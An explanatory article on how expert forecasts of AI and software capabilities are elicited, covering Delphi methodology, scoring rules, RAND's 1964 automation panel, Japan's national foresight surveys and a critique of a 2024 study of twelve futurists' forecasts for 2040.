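# Expert forecasts of AI and software capabilities by 2040 and how they are elicited

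## What expert elicitation is and how a Delphi study works

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgements, often as numbers, on a question that data cannot yet settle. Safety engineers use it to estimate the risks of earthquakes and nuclear waste storage. Since the 1960s researchers have also used it to forecast when computers will acquire particular abilities, and in several recent studies they ask experts what artificial intelligence (AI) and other software will do by 2040. Many of these are Delphi studies, in which a panel of experts separately answers the same questions in two or more rounds. After each round, the panellists see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and may then revise their own. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, devised the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s for military forecasting.

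The case for asking experts is strongest when statistical techniques are unworkable. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, start from such situations, where judgement may be the only basis for a forecast. For some questions about AI, forecasters can also use trends. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count the growth of computing power among the trends with real predictive value. Tests of what AI systems can do are less helpful because leading tests often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems get nearly everything right and scores can barely rise further. Even a good trend in test scores would not show when hospitals or law firms will rely on the software, since that also depends on cost, regulation and what customers accept.

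In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) placed the products of expert judgement on a scale from knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it, to speculation, which has little or none. He called the broad area between them opinion, and included judgement, insight and even wisdom in it. He warned that any opinion has a reasonable chance of being false, even if the person who holds it is distinguished.

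A forecast attaches a date, a quantity or a probability to an outcome, so events can show it to be wrong. A scenario describes one way things might go in enough detail to plan for, with or without a probability. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for crises without first agreeing on the odds, choosing cases that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. Researchers can turn a scenario into a forecast by asking how likely it is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked experts which description the panel would then judge closest to reality. On average, the experts gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%.

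### The steps of a Delphi study

Researchers choose Delphi panellists for their knowledge, and almost never at random. In *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) draw on more than 40 of their own Delphi studies and recommend a deliberately mixed panel, because a different set of people can produce a different result. Olaf Helmer, one of the method's creators, thought that very narrow specialists might not make the best panellists. Rowe and Wright suggest a panel of 5 to 20 people, while online panels without a discussion can include hundreds. It is usually worth inviting more people than the study needs, since Khodyakov and colleagues report that losing half the panel or more is not rare. Drop-out can also create a misleading appearance of growing agreement, because if the people who leave are the ones who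 disagreed with the majority, the remaining answers move closer together even though nobody has changed their mind.

In a classical Delphi study, the panel first answers open questions about which issues matter, and the researchers use the replies to build a structured questionnaire. Many researchers skip this stage and write the questions themselves. Some who include it call it round zero and others call it round one, so two studies that both report three rounds may have different numbers of stages.

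An invented panel of seven people, A to G, is asked in what year driverless taxis will first carry more than half of all taxi passengers in Rome. The question needs resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for judging the outcome of a forecasting question. Here they would need to cover whose passenger figures count, whether a car is driverless if someone can steer it remotely, and what happens if the city stops publishing the data. Without such rules, a panellist who answers 2034 and one who answers 2045 may expect the same future and differ only over the meaning of "driverless".

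The seven answer as follows, first alone and then after seeing a summary.

| Panellist | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2031 | 2033 |
| B | 2033 | 2034 |
| C | 2034 | 2035 |
| D | 2036 | 2036 |
| E | 2040 | 2038 |
| F | 2045 | 2040 |
| G | 2070 | 2070 |
| Median | 2036 | 2036 |
| Interquartile range | 2033 to 2045 | 2034 to 2040 |

The median forecast is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, here the fourth of seven. The interquartile range holds the middle half of the answers, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. With seven people, a simple way to find it is to take the middle answer of the three below the median and the middle answer of the three above. Spreadsheets often interpolate instead, which would give 2033.5 to 2042.5 for the first round. The choice of formula matters on a panel this small. Researchers tend to prefer the median to the mean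 because one extreme answer cannot change it much. The first-round mean is 2041, five years later than the median, only because of G's answer. If G had written 2200, the mean would have been 2060 and the median would still be 2036.

After the first round, the researchers send each panellist a report with the median, the quartiles and, in a well-run study, that person's own earlier answer. They also pass on panellists' reasons, without names. In the classical procedure, only panellists outside the quartiles, here A and G, have to explain their answers. Rowe and Wright prefer to collect reasons from everyone, because two people can give the same year for different reasons. G might argue that taxi licensing will cause decades of delay, a point that E may have missed or already rejected.

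The panellists then answer again. In the example, the interquartile range shrinks from twelve years to six, which Delphi researchers call convergence. Panellists may keep their earlier answers, as G does.

Researchers also need a rule for stopping. They can fix the number of rounds beforehand, or continue until the panel reaches consensus (agreement that meets a threshold set by the study, such as 75% of panellists giving the same answer) or stability (answers that hardly change from one round to the next). Khodyakov and colleagues recommend a fixed number, and two or three rounds are usual. They advise against stopping only at consensus, because tired panellists may give in just to finish. Rowe and Wright prefer stability, and note that it does not require agreement. If G has a sound reason for answering 2070, a fourth and fifth round are unlikely to change that answer.

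The panel's forecast is normally the median of the last round, with every panellist counting equally. Dalkey argued that, whatever the true answer is, the median is at least as close to it as half of the panel. Suppose the taxis pass the mark in 2043. The second-round median of 2036 is then seven years off, and everyone who answered 2036 or earlier is off by at least as much. The whole panel may still be decades off, but Dalkey's argument is a reason to prefer the median to the answer of one panellist picked at random.

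### What the features are for

Dalkey designed each part of the procedure to counter a particular fault of committees. In a meeting, the person who talks most sways the group, though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Anonymity weakens that influence. It also lets people change their minds without losing face, which the repeated rounds depend on. A second round is pointless if a professor who said 2045 in front of colleagues feels bound to defend that date.

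Controlled feedback addresses what Dalkey called noise, the part of a discussion that concerns the participants' interests rather than the problem. The researchers decide what information passes between panellists, which in the simplest version is only the median and quartiles of their answers. Finally, the group's answer is a statistic, so panellists don't have to agree with it, and their answers can still differ widely at the end.

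A panellist who learns only that most others said 2036 may conform without seeing any argument for that date. Rowe and Wright worry that purely statistical feedback may bring back the group pressure that the Delphi was meant to remove, and this is the main argument for circulating panellists' reasons as well. Convergence alone is therefore weak evidence that a forecast has improved, and experiments on whether further rounds make panels more accurate have given mixed results.

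### Variants and neighbouring methods

Delphi studies vary in design. In the modified Delphi common in medicine, 9 to 18 experts rate treatments, meet in person to discuss their differences, and rate the treatments again. Meeting in person removes much of the anonymity. In a policy Delphi, researchers deliberately recruit people with opposing views and try to map their disagreement rather than reduce it.

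A real-time Delphi runs continuously on a website instead of in rounds. Panellists log in, answer, see the current median, interquartile range and comments, and can change their answers as often as they like until the site closes. This saves weeks, and Khodyakov and colleagues cite research in which the results resembled those of ordinary Delphi studies. But the first people to log in see a summary of very few answers, and later visitors see a different one, so it is hard to say what feedback the panel as a whole responded to.

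In a one-round survey, each person answers once without seeing anyone else's answers. This makes it practical to survey thousands of people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), for example, collected answers from 2,778 researchers. The answers are independent of one another, which is an advantage, but respondents who misread the question or miss an obvious consideration have no chance to correct their answers.

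In a forecasting tournament, participants answer questions that events will settle, usually soon, and the organisers score everyone. Tournaments are valuable because they show who is good at forecasting. The term "superforecaster" comes from this work and means a person selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments. Murphy and colleagues use it mainly for people who finished a year in the top 2% of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services.

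In a repeated panel, the same people answer questions over months or years. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Murphy and colleagues run, sends its members a new survey every month and sometimes repeats an old question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered one question twice, nine months apart. This differs from a two-round Delphi in why people are likely to revise their answers. Delphi rounds typically last one to eight weeks, so feedback is the most likely cause of any revision, whereas nine months of AI development brings plenty of news that could change people's minds.

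### Two ways of asking when

All these methods have to ask about timing, usually in one of two ways. With fixed years, the researcher names a year and asks how likely the event is to have happened by then. With fixed probabilities, the researcher names a probability, such as 50%, and asks for the year by which the event is that likely to have happened.

Suppose panellist D thinks there is a 25% chance that driverless taxis will pass the mark in Rome by 2032, a 50% chance by 2036 and a 75% chance by 2048. A researcher could get these figures by naming the three years and asking for the chances, or by naming the chances and asking for the years. Either way, the answers are points on a rising curve, and a perfectly consistent person would give the same curve both times.

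Respondents give different forecasts depending on whether they are asked to name years or to give the chances for set years. Grace and colleagues put each form of the question to half of their respondents, asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% point was 17 years away for respondents who named years and 34 years away for those who gave chances, or about 2040 and 2057 counting from the survey in late 2023. In a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asking for years shortened timelines by 57%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had earlier found the same effect on every prediction question in its survey. It found no clear guidance on which form is more accurate and averaged the two, as Grace and colleagues later did. Averaging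 is reasonable when no one knows which form is better, but it makes the headline year depend partly on a choice about wording, and studies that used different forms are not directly comparable.

D's three figures form a quantile forecast, which gives several values, each with a stated chance that the outcome will fall below it. The 16 years between D's 25% and 75% points measure D's own uncertainty, while the panel's first-round interquartile range of 12 years measures the spread of seven people's central answers. The two are easy to confuse because both run from a 25th to a 75th percentile. Every panel member could give 2036 as a central answer and still think that anything from 2030 to 2060 was possible.

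The details of a question can greatly affect what its forecasts mean. In a recent example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, assuming it arrived before 2100. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The question defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Since no statistical office publishes such a figure, the question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI arriving before 2100. Multiplying this by the 50% forecast, a rough method because both figures are medians, puts the overall chance by 2050 nearer 40% than 50%.

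### Scoring forecasts

Once a question has resolved, researchers can score the forecasts. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event happens, a 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and a 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Lower is better. Had the event not happened, the same forecasts would have scored 0.36 and 0.04. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. (Brier's original formula adds the error on the "no" side as well, which doubles all these figures, so scores from different sources need checking before anyone compares them.)

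The square removes the incentive to exaggerate. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives the example of a simpler rule that rewards exaggeration. Under that rule, a forecaster's score is the probability they placed on what actually happened, and higher is better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points from reporting 60%, but 0.6 points from reporting 100%.

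Under the Brier score, a forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.6 × (1 − r)² + 0.4 × r² for reporting a probability r. That comes to 0.40 at r = 1, 0.25 at r = 0.5 and 0.24 at r = 0.6, which is the minimum. Whatever the forecaster believes, the expected penalty is smallest when the report matches that belief. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Witkowski et al. (2021) trace them to meteorologists in the 1950s, who wanted both honest forecasts and a way to compare forecasters. But if only the top scorer wins a prize, an extreme guess can give the forecaster a better chance of winning than an honest 60%.

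Raw scores also depend on how hard the questions were. To account for this, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open compares each person's daily Brier score with the median score of all current forecasts, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

Most forecasts for 2040 can't be scored until then, but a forecast of whether an event will happen by 2040 can be scored as soon as the event happens. If a panellist gave a milestone a 10% chance by 2040 and it happened in 2026, their Brier score for that question would be 0.81.

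## Early Delphi forecasts of computing in the United States and Japan

Forecasts from the 1960s are old enough to check against events. The best known come from a Delphi study that Theodore Gordon, a consultant to RAND, ran there with Olaf Helmer in 1963 and 1964. They asked six panels about the next fifty years and published the results in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). The panel on automation covered most of the questions about computers, and the others covered scientific breakthroughs, population, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

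### RAND's automation panel

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. RAND employed 35 of them and used another seven as consultants. The largest groups were engineers (20), physical scientists (17), and mathematicians and logicians (14). There were also 12 economists and five writers. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke took part, as did Richard Hamming, a mathematician known for codes that let computers correct errors in data.

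The automation panel was small and its membership kept changing. It returned 10 questionnaires in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. Some newcomers came from other panels, whose members received copies of every questionnaire and could volunteer answers. Gordon and Helmer reported that 15% of panellists answered all four questionnaires, 19% answered three, 23% two and 42% only one. Those figures fit a panel of 26 people, of whom four answered every round and 11 answered just once. Gordon and Helmer thought this turnover would hinder convergence, but on such a small panel, newcomers with middling views could just as easily produce convergence.

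The rounds were about two months apart. In the first, panellists named developments they expected in automation. In the second, they divided 100 percentage points among several future periods for each development, and the researchers calculated the year by which each panellist gave it a 50% chance. For gradual changes, panellists dated the point at which the effect on society would no longer be negligible. In later rounds, they gave the years by which they thought each development 50% and 90% likely. They also saw the majority view and some of the reasons for disagreeing with it. One objection to automated diagnosis, for instance, was that bacteria and viruses keep adapting, so the method would need constant revision.

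Gordon and Helmer published most of the results as a chart of medians and quartiles but gave exact dates for five of the automation panel's items.

| Item | Median | Quartiles | Outcome by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft and predicts their paths | 1974 | 1970 to 1977 | Computers tracked aircraft at US control centres by the mid-1970s, but not all aircraft |
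| Widespread automatic decision-making by managers in industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977 to 1997 | Common in pricing and lending, but not in national planning |
| A machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984 to 2000 | Not before 2023 |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends human intelligence | 2010 | 1985 to 2600 | Not yet; brain implants help some paralysed people to communicate |
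| International agreements that use the output of automation to guarantee everyone an economic minimum | 2024 | 2018 to 2100 | Not yet |

The chart lists the items in order of their median dates, so an item's position gives a rough date even where the text has none. Nine items fall between air traffic control in 1974 and automatic decision-making in 1979. The panel was about right on two of them, a direct link from shops to banks for checking credit and automated searching for legal information. Card networks began to authorise payments electronically in 1973, and terminals spread through shops in the 1980s. The Lexis database offered automated legal searches to lawyers from 1973.

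The automation panel's forecast for an automatic translator that used correct grammar was much too early. Free translation websites appeared in the late 1990s, but their output was often ungrammatical until Google and others switched to neural networks about 2016, some 40 years after the panel's date. The science panel, whose item did not mention grammar, expected translators even sooner, between 1971 and 1975. The automation panel also expected automation of offices and services to displace 25% of the work force by the late 1970s, but office employment in the United States grew during that decade. Nearly all the panellists thought unemployment from automation was a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheavals.

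These few items suggest that the panel was better at predicting when systems for storing, finding and sending records would arrive than when systems that handle language would. In 1964 engineers could already see how to build record systems, and the remaining obstacles were mostly cost and installation, but nobody yet knew how to make a machine translate well.

The IQ question shows how forecasters can move toward agreement on a wrong date. The researchers first asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". In the third round they asked instead about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the quartiles were 1985 and 2025. In the fourth round they explained that "comprehends" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English,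 possibly with diagrams. The median then moved to 1990 and the upper quartile to 2000.

Gordon and Helmer gave this as an example of how they hoped clearer wording would affect consensus. But AI systems that could take in a page of printed questions and diagrams reached the general public only in 2023. The date when one first scored above 150 depends on which test is used and whether its questions were in the training data. Even 2023 is 33 years after the median forecast and 23 years after the upper quartile. Panelists who answered around 2025 in the third round were much closer than most of the final panel.

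The automation panel's final answers about the IQ machine were also unusually close together. Across the whole study, the width of the interquartile range was on average about equal to the number of years until the median date, and a third of the range fell before the median. For a median 26 years away, that would give a range from 1981 to 2007, but the panel's range for the IQ machine was ten years narrower. Panellists' 90% dates were typically 1.8 times as far away as their 50% dates. If the IQ question followed that pattern, the typical panellist was 90% confident that such a machine would exist by about 2011.

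Gordon and Helmer then combined the six panels' medians into short descriptions of the future. In their world of 1984, automatic translating machines improve communication between countries. By 2000 there are sophisticated machines with high IQs, and a universal language has evolved through automated communication. They wrote these as plain statements, although each rested on a date by which the middle panellist thought the event only 50% likely. If ten such statements were independent and each had a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Gordon and Helmer cautioned readers to treat the forecasts with some reservation, but such descriptions make the uncertainty hard to see.

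*Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) was a Delphi study devoted entirely to AI. It considered plausible applications of AI and how they might affect society. The four researchers worked at Lockheed's research laboratory in Palo Alto and at the Stanford Research Institute. They presented the study at that year's international AI conference, which held three sessions on the field's funding, applications and impact.

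### Japan's national surveys

Japan took up the method on a much larger scale. Since 1971 it has run a national Delphi survey of science and technology about every five years to inform the government's research policy. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), part of the science ministry, now runs the surveys. Cuhls (2016), who studies foresight in Japan, notes that Delphi was originally meant to assess science and technology, and especially to estimate when developments would be realised. The timing of developments is still one of the main questions in the Japanese surveys.

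RAND's panellists proposed their own items, whereas in Japan committees of experts write the topics beforehand. *第11回科学技術予測調査 ST Foresight 2019 の概要*, NISTEP's summary of its 11th survey, reports that 74 committee members chose 702 topics for 2019 and that about 5,300 experts from universities, companies and government took part in the two rounds. The survey's target year was 2040, although it covered the period up to 2050.

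The 12th survey, whose results NISTEP added to its database in 2025, covers about 836 topics and extends to 2055. In its call for respondents, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), NISTEP asked experts to judge each topic's importance, how Japan compares with other countries, when the topic will be realised, and what Japan should deal with first to bring it about. The first round ran from 20 June to 31 July 2024. Only people who answered it could take part in the second, planned for August and September.

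NISTEP (2024) said in a notice, which a Japanese learned society forwarded to its members, that the second round was meant to make opinions converge, and it encouraged readers to tell their colleagues about the survey. Recruiting this way brings in thousands of people, but they largely select themselves. Researchers may be most willing to answer questions about the technology they work on, and they may also be the most hopeful about it, so adding respondents would not correct any resulting bias.

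The second round has a fairly small effect. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compared the answers before and after repetition in the survey before the 2019 one. They found that answers converged most on the dates. For around 20% of topics the second round moved the expected date two or three years later, and the spread of answers often narrowed by about five years. In RAND's IQ question the date moved earlier, so seeing other people's answers does not always make experts more optimistic.

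The choice of topics limits what a survey like this can foresee. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched NISTEP's database of about 10,000 topics from all the surveys for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" in Japanese, and found 122 matching topics. The 1987 survey had 13 and the 1992 survey 14, during and just after a boom in AI research, but the number fell to one in 2005 and none in 2010. Two years later a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which set off the current boom. The number of topics rose to six in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in the 12th survey. The search would miss topics that used neither term, such as one on speech recognition. Even so, the counts seem to follow what was fashionable a few years earlier, when the committees were writing the topics.

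The 12th survey's AI topics range from office work to science. Those with the highest importance scores include using AI to create jobs and halve working hours (86), preventing the spread of disinformation (85) and supporting policy-making (85). A general-purpose AI that equals or exceeds experts scores 79, and measures to prepare for an AI that surpasses humans score 78. An AI that can propose hypotheses and test them by experiment scores 72, and a personal AI for each individual scores 63. Among all 122 topics, 30 score 80 or more. The scores measure how much each topic matters to the respondents, not how likely it is or how soon it will come.

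Some topics recur across the surveys. A workstation that takes over a secretary's work appeared in 1987 and 1992, and a system to replace secretarial work appeared in 2019. A chip that understands emotions appeared in three consecutive surveys from 1997 to 2005, while its importance score fell from 64 to 49. An artificial intelligence that joins integrated circuits to living cells stayed in for four surveys and was then dropped. The 2019 survey included a society in which AI is widespread and 30% of working-age people do not work. Fifty-five years earlier, RAND's panel had expected automation to displace a quarter of the work force by the late 1970s.

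### How many old topics came true

As part of its ninth survey in 2009 and 2010, NISTEP checked the topics from its first five surveys, which were then roughly 20 to 40 years old. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study of these realisation rates by the Institute for Future Engineering, reports that about 70% of the topics had come true, fully or partly. The institute also compared the surveys' realisation rates roughly 20 years after each survey.

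| Survey | Realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Realised at least partly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% | 84% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% |
| Fifth | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% |

Whether the forecasts got worse depends on how partly realised topics are counted. If only fully realised topics count, the rate fell from 28% in the first survey to 10% in the fifth. If partly realised topics count as well, it rose from 64% to 68%. If each partly realised topic counts as half, it fell from 46% to 39%. More than half the topics in every survey after the first were judged partly realised, so the result depends more on how the judges interpreted "partly" than on anything else in the table.

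The 70% figure is the share of topics that had come true by the time of the check, whether or not they did so when the respondents expected, so it doesn't measure how accurate their dates were. A topic forecast for 1985 that came true in 2005 would count as a success. But respondents in the fifth survey, in 1991, could give dates up to about 2020, so some of the topics that had not come true after 20 years were not yet due. The rates also cover every field from medicine to space, so they don't show how well the surveys did on software.

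A vaguely worded topic gives the judge even more freedom. One example is RAND's forecast of a translator with correct grammar. From the late 1970s, a Canadian system translated weather bulletins from English into French well enough for daily use. A judge who asks only whether such a machine existed could call the forecast correct almost to the year. Another might require the machine to translate an ordinary newspaper article and would choose a date near 2016. A third might wait until a machine could translate a novel or a contract. Their dates could differ by decades even if they agreed on every fact about the history of translation software.

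*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short retrospective published by RAND, shows how generously forecasts can be judged. Bauman lists automated translators among the predictions that came true, without considering how late they were, and adds that robotics has eliminated some jobs. The panel made a far stronger claim, that automation would displace a quarter of the work force, and some jobs had already been eliminated by 1964.

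The same difficulty affects forecasts made outside the Delphi tradition. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation, reviewed how judges had scored 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in the 1960s as likely by 2000. The judges rated about 45% as accurate, but many items were too ambiguous to assess confidently. One was "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which almost any new exercise class would satisfy. Open Philanthropy also points out that nobody had asked other contemporary experts about the same 100 items, so there is no way to tell whether 45% was a good score. NISTEP's 70% has the same weakness, because a committee could raise it by choosing easier topics.

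Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous, and that they had asked for a single date for things that happen gradually. One of their panellists made the same complaint. Detailed resolution criteria would have helped, but Gordon and Helmer thought some ambiguity was unavoidable because questions written like legal contracts would put off many respondents.

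## Twelve futurists on computing in 2040

Loose wording is still common in forecasting studies. For *Interlinked Computing in 2040*, a far smaller project than Japan's surveys, Weir, Dyson and colleagues (2024) asked twelve experts how computing would change by 2040 and what might go wrong. The researchers, from universities in Lancaster and Manchester, were mainly interested in interlinked systems, where software from different organisations works together, as in a smart electricity grid. They published enough detail for readers to see that the wording of a forecast changed between the panel's answers and the press release.

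### From interviews to tallies

Weir and colleagues wanted to know which new technologies organisations would adopt by 2040, what problems these would ease or worsen, who would be responsible for failures, and what might help. They wrote enough open questions to fill about an hour, tested them on two people in similar fields, and revised the ones that had not worked well.

The researchers began by recruiting futurists whom the lead author, Charles Weir, knew personally, and those contacts led them to others. Recruitment took several months. Five of the twelve panellists were professional futurists. The others were two chief technology officers at software companies, the head of a start-up, a professor, a smartphone journalist, a researcher on smart grids and a specialist in smart buildings. Ten of the twelve had at least 30 years' experience in research or industry. The article describes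 none of them as a specialist in AI or quantum computing, although three of the five published forecasts concern those subjects.

In the first round, the researchers interviewed nine people by video. Two researchers separately labelled the themes in each transcript, then met to compare their findings. The team condensed the interviews into 36 statements, posted them online as *Interlinked Computing* (2023), and sent them to the panel as a questionnaire. Six of the nine filled it in, and the researchers interviewed the other three again after technical trouble with the questionnaire. Three new people then joined, two by interview and one by form, so a quarter of the people counted in the final tallies had no part in producing the statements.

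One researcher then searched the forms and transcripts for agreement and disagreement. Five of the twelve futurists had answered in conversation, so the tallies depend partly on how the researcher interpreted what they said.

Weir and colleagues call this a two-round Delphi study, but it amounts to the open first stage of a classical Delphi followed by a single round of ratings. The panellists rated each statement only once and never learned how many others had agreed with it, so the results can't show whether their views were converging or stable. The open stage was a strength, though, because the experts raised the issues themselves.

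GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, funded the research through a partnership with universities in north-west England. Its terms required a review of the article for secret, sensitive or personal information. There is no sign that the review changed the results. The funder's interests may have had more influence on the researchers' choice to ask about security, safety and accountability. N8 Research's *The North West Partnership for Security and Trust* lists the project alongside work on AI security and the resilience of digital infrastructure. A panel asked about problems will mostly describe problems, and Weir and colleagues were surprised to collect fewer solutions than negative forecasts.

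Every interviewee discussed AI as the leading concern, probably in part because the study coincided with a wave of media interest in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video).

### The forecasts and the remedies

The researchers stated each of the five forecasts in the main text of their article, then restated it in different words, with a tally, in the closing summary.

| Subject | Forecast in the main text | Forecast in the summary | Agreed, of those with an opinion | Share of all twelve |
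| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety | Competition between states and between big technology companies will have led developers to cut corners | Cutting corners will have led to major disasters | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| Quantum computing | Its impact will be limited | It will only be starting to have an impact | 3 of 7 | 25% |
| Ownership tokens | People will own public web assets and trade them with technology such as tokens | Trade in such tokens will be widespread | 10 of 10 | 83% |
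| Truth and fiction | Telling them apart will be harder, because AI can mass-produce doubtful content | Telling them apart will become difficult | 8 of 10 | 67% |
| Accidents and attacks | Telling them apart will be harder, because systems are complex and decentralised | Organisations will become unable to tell them apart | 5 of 7 | 42% |

The experts often blamed corner-cutting on rivalry between powerful states rather than between companies. They also frequently mentioned regulatory capture, in which large companies gain enough influence over regulators to weaken the rules. A panellist who blamed only states could still agree with a sentence that named both states and companies, so the 12 out of 12 result does not mean that the panel agreed about the cause.

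The forecast about tokens is harder to reconcile with the rest of the interviews. A token here is a digital record of ownership that people can transfer but not copy. Tokens usually run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. *The Rise of Tokenization* (Adrian, Cabedo and Mancini-Griffoli, 2026) defines tokenisation as issuing and transferring assets on blockchain-based systems. Yet most of Weir's interviewees who mentioned blockchain dismissed the idea that it would bring major change, and one called it irrelevant. Weir and colleagues reply that people could trade tokens with or without a blockchain. That is possible, but it is still unclear what the ten who agreed with the forecast had in mind.

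Only the forecast about accidents and attacks deals mainly with interlinked systems. When the systems of several organisations fail one after another, each organisation sees only part of the failure and may not share what it knows. This makes it hard for investigators to find the root cause and so to tell a mistake from sabotage.

The panel also considered remedies, and eleven of the twelve members supported laws on AI safety together with safety rules for the AI that governments buy. Everyone with an opinion supported degree courses that combine technical subjects with legislation (ten of ten) and help from social scientists (eleven of eleven). Support was weakest, at five of seven, for "ambient accountability", which means building safety audits and checks on results into the software itself. Weir and colleagues themselves also proposed investing in responsible ways of developing AI and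 in fact-checked sources of information, but gave no tally of support for either.

Eleven of the 12 panellists supported AI legislation, although several expected it to have little effect because countries have different interests and big companies would bend the rules in their own favour. *The top risks from technology that we'll be facing by the year 2040*, the team's article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, begins its list of remedies with software that checks itself, which had the least support.

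Weir and colleagues found that panellists rejected forecasts for different reasons. Some expected the same thing on another time scale, some doubted that it would have much impact, and others expected an incompatible outcome. A tally counts all of these people together, which makes the quantum result very hard to interpret. Four of the seven people with an opinion disagreed that quantum computing would only be starting to matter by 2040, but some of them expected faster progress and others expected little use of the technology. The second group would presumably accept the forecast as worded in the main text, which says that the impact of quantum computing will be limited. If each group had at least one member, between four and six of the seven would accept that wording, while only three accepted the wording used in the tally.

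### Selection, missing opinions and rewording

The researchers chose five forecasts from 36 statements, which gave them a great deal of influence over the picture that readers got. They chose after the answers were in, looking for a cross-section of the results and for forecasts of general interest that had at least some support. If they had decided beforehand to publish every statement that 75% of those with an opinion accepted, they would have left out the forecasts about quantum computing and about accidents and attacks, and might have included others. A grid in their article shows each person's view of ten statements, all connected with the chosen five. Without the same information about the rest, readers can't judge how typical the chosen ones are.

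The meaning of agreement is also sometimes unclear, because the team described the 36 statements as both predictions and concerns that need research now. A person can agree that a danger needs research and still think it will probably never happen.

The tallies leave out everyone without an opinion, which is sensible for a retail consultant who knows little about quantum computing. But the researchers used the same white cells for people who were unsure, and being unsure is a view about a forecast. The tallies therefore also leave out anyone who has thought hard about whether investigators will still be able to recognise cyberattacks in 2040 and puts the chance at 50%. Five people agreed with that forecast, two disagreed, and five were unsure or had no opinion. Reporting all three numbers would have been better than "5/7", which looks like a clear majority although fewer than half the panel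 agreed.

Lancaster University's press release, *Misinformation and irresponsible AI*, omits the tallies and lists all five forecasts under the words "The experts forecast that". One of them is the quantum forecast, which three of the twelve experts supported in the published tally.

The change to the AI safety forecast is the most serious. In the main text, all twelve experts agreed that competition would lead developers to cut corners. In the summary, Weir and colleagues reported the same 12 out of 12 agreement for the much stronger claim that cutting corners will have led to major disasters. Yet the panel disagreed about whether an incident would kill a million people, which has a separate row in the grid. Two experts thought it was reasonable to expect such an incident by 2040 if developers deployed AI irresponsibly. Others did not, although several suggested that there might be many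 smaller incidents, perhaps with ten thousand deaths each.

An incident that kills ten thousand people is a major disaster by any ordinary standard, so more than two of the futurists may well have expected major disasters. But "several" does not mean all twelve, and the article does not count how many expected disasters with fewer than a million deaths. The evidence shows at most that everyone expected developers to cut corners and some expected many people to die as a result.

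Lancaster University was more careful on this point in its press release, writing that many of the experts were concerned that developers could cut corners, and that the panel disagreed about incidents with many deaths. In The Conversation, the team wrote that risky uses of AI could lead to disasters, and imagined a software error that makes large numbers of cars behave erratically on the same day. But they used stronger language there about the other dangers. The panel had expected truth to be harder to recognise, whereas the team wrote that it might be "impossible to determine" and that cyber sabotage would become invisible. Readers who learned of the study from that article would have had no reason to suspect that seven of the twelve experts had not endorsed the forecast about sabotage.

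### Scoring the forecasts in 2040

The panellists gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. If twelve people each think an event is 60% likely, a researcher who asks whether they agree that it will happen may well record 12 out of 12, even though every panellist sees a 40% chance that it won't. The forecasts also lack resolution criteria. Some would need only a number, while others would need measurements from the early 2020s to compare with those from 2040.

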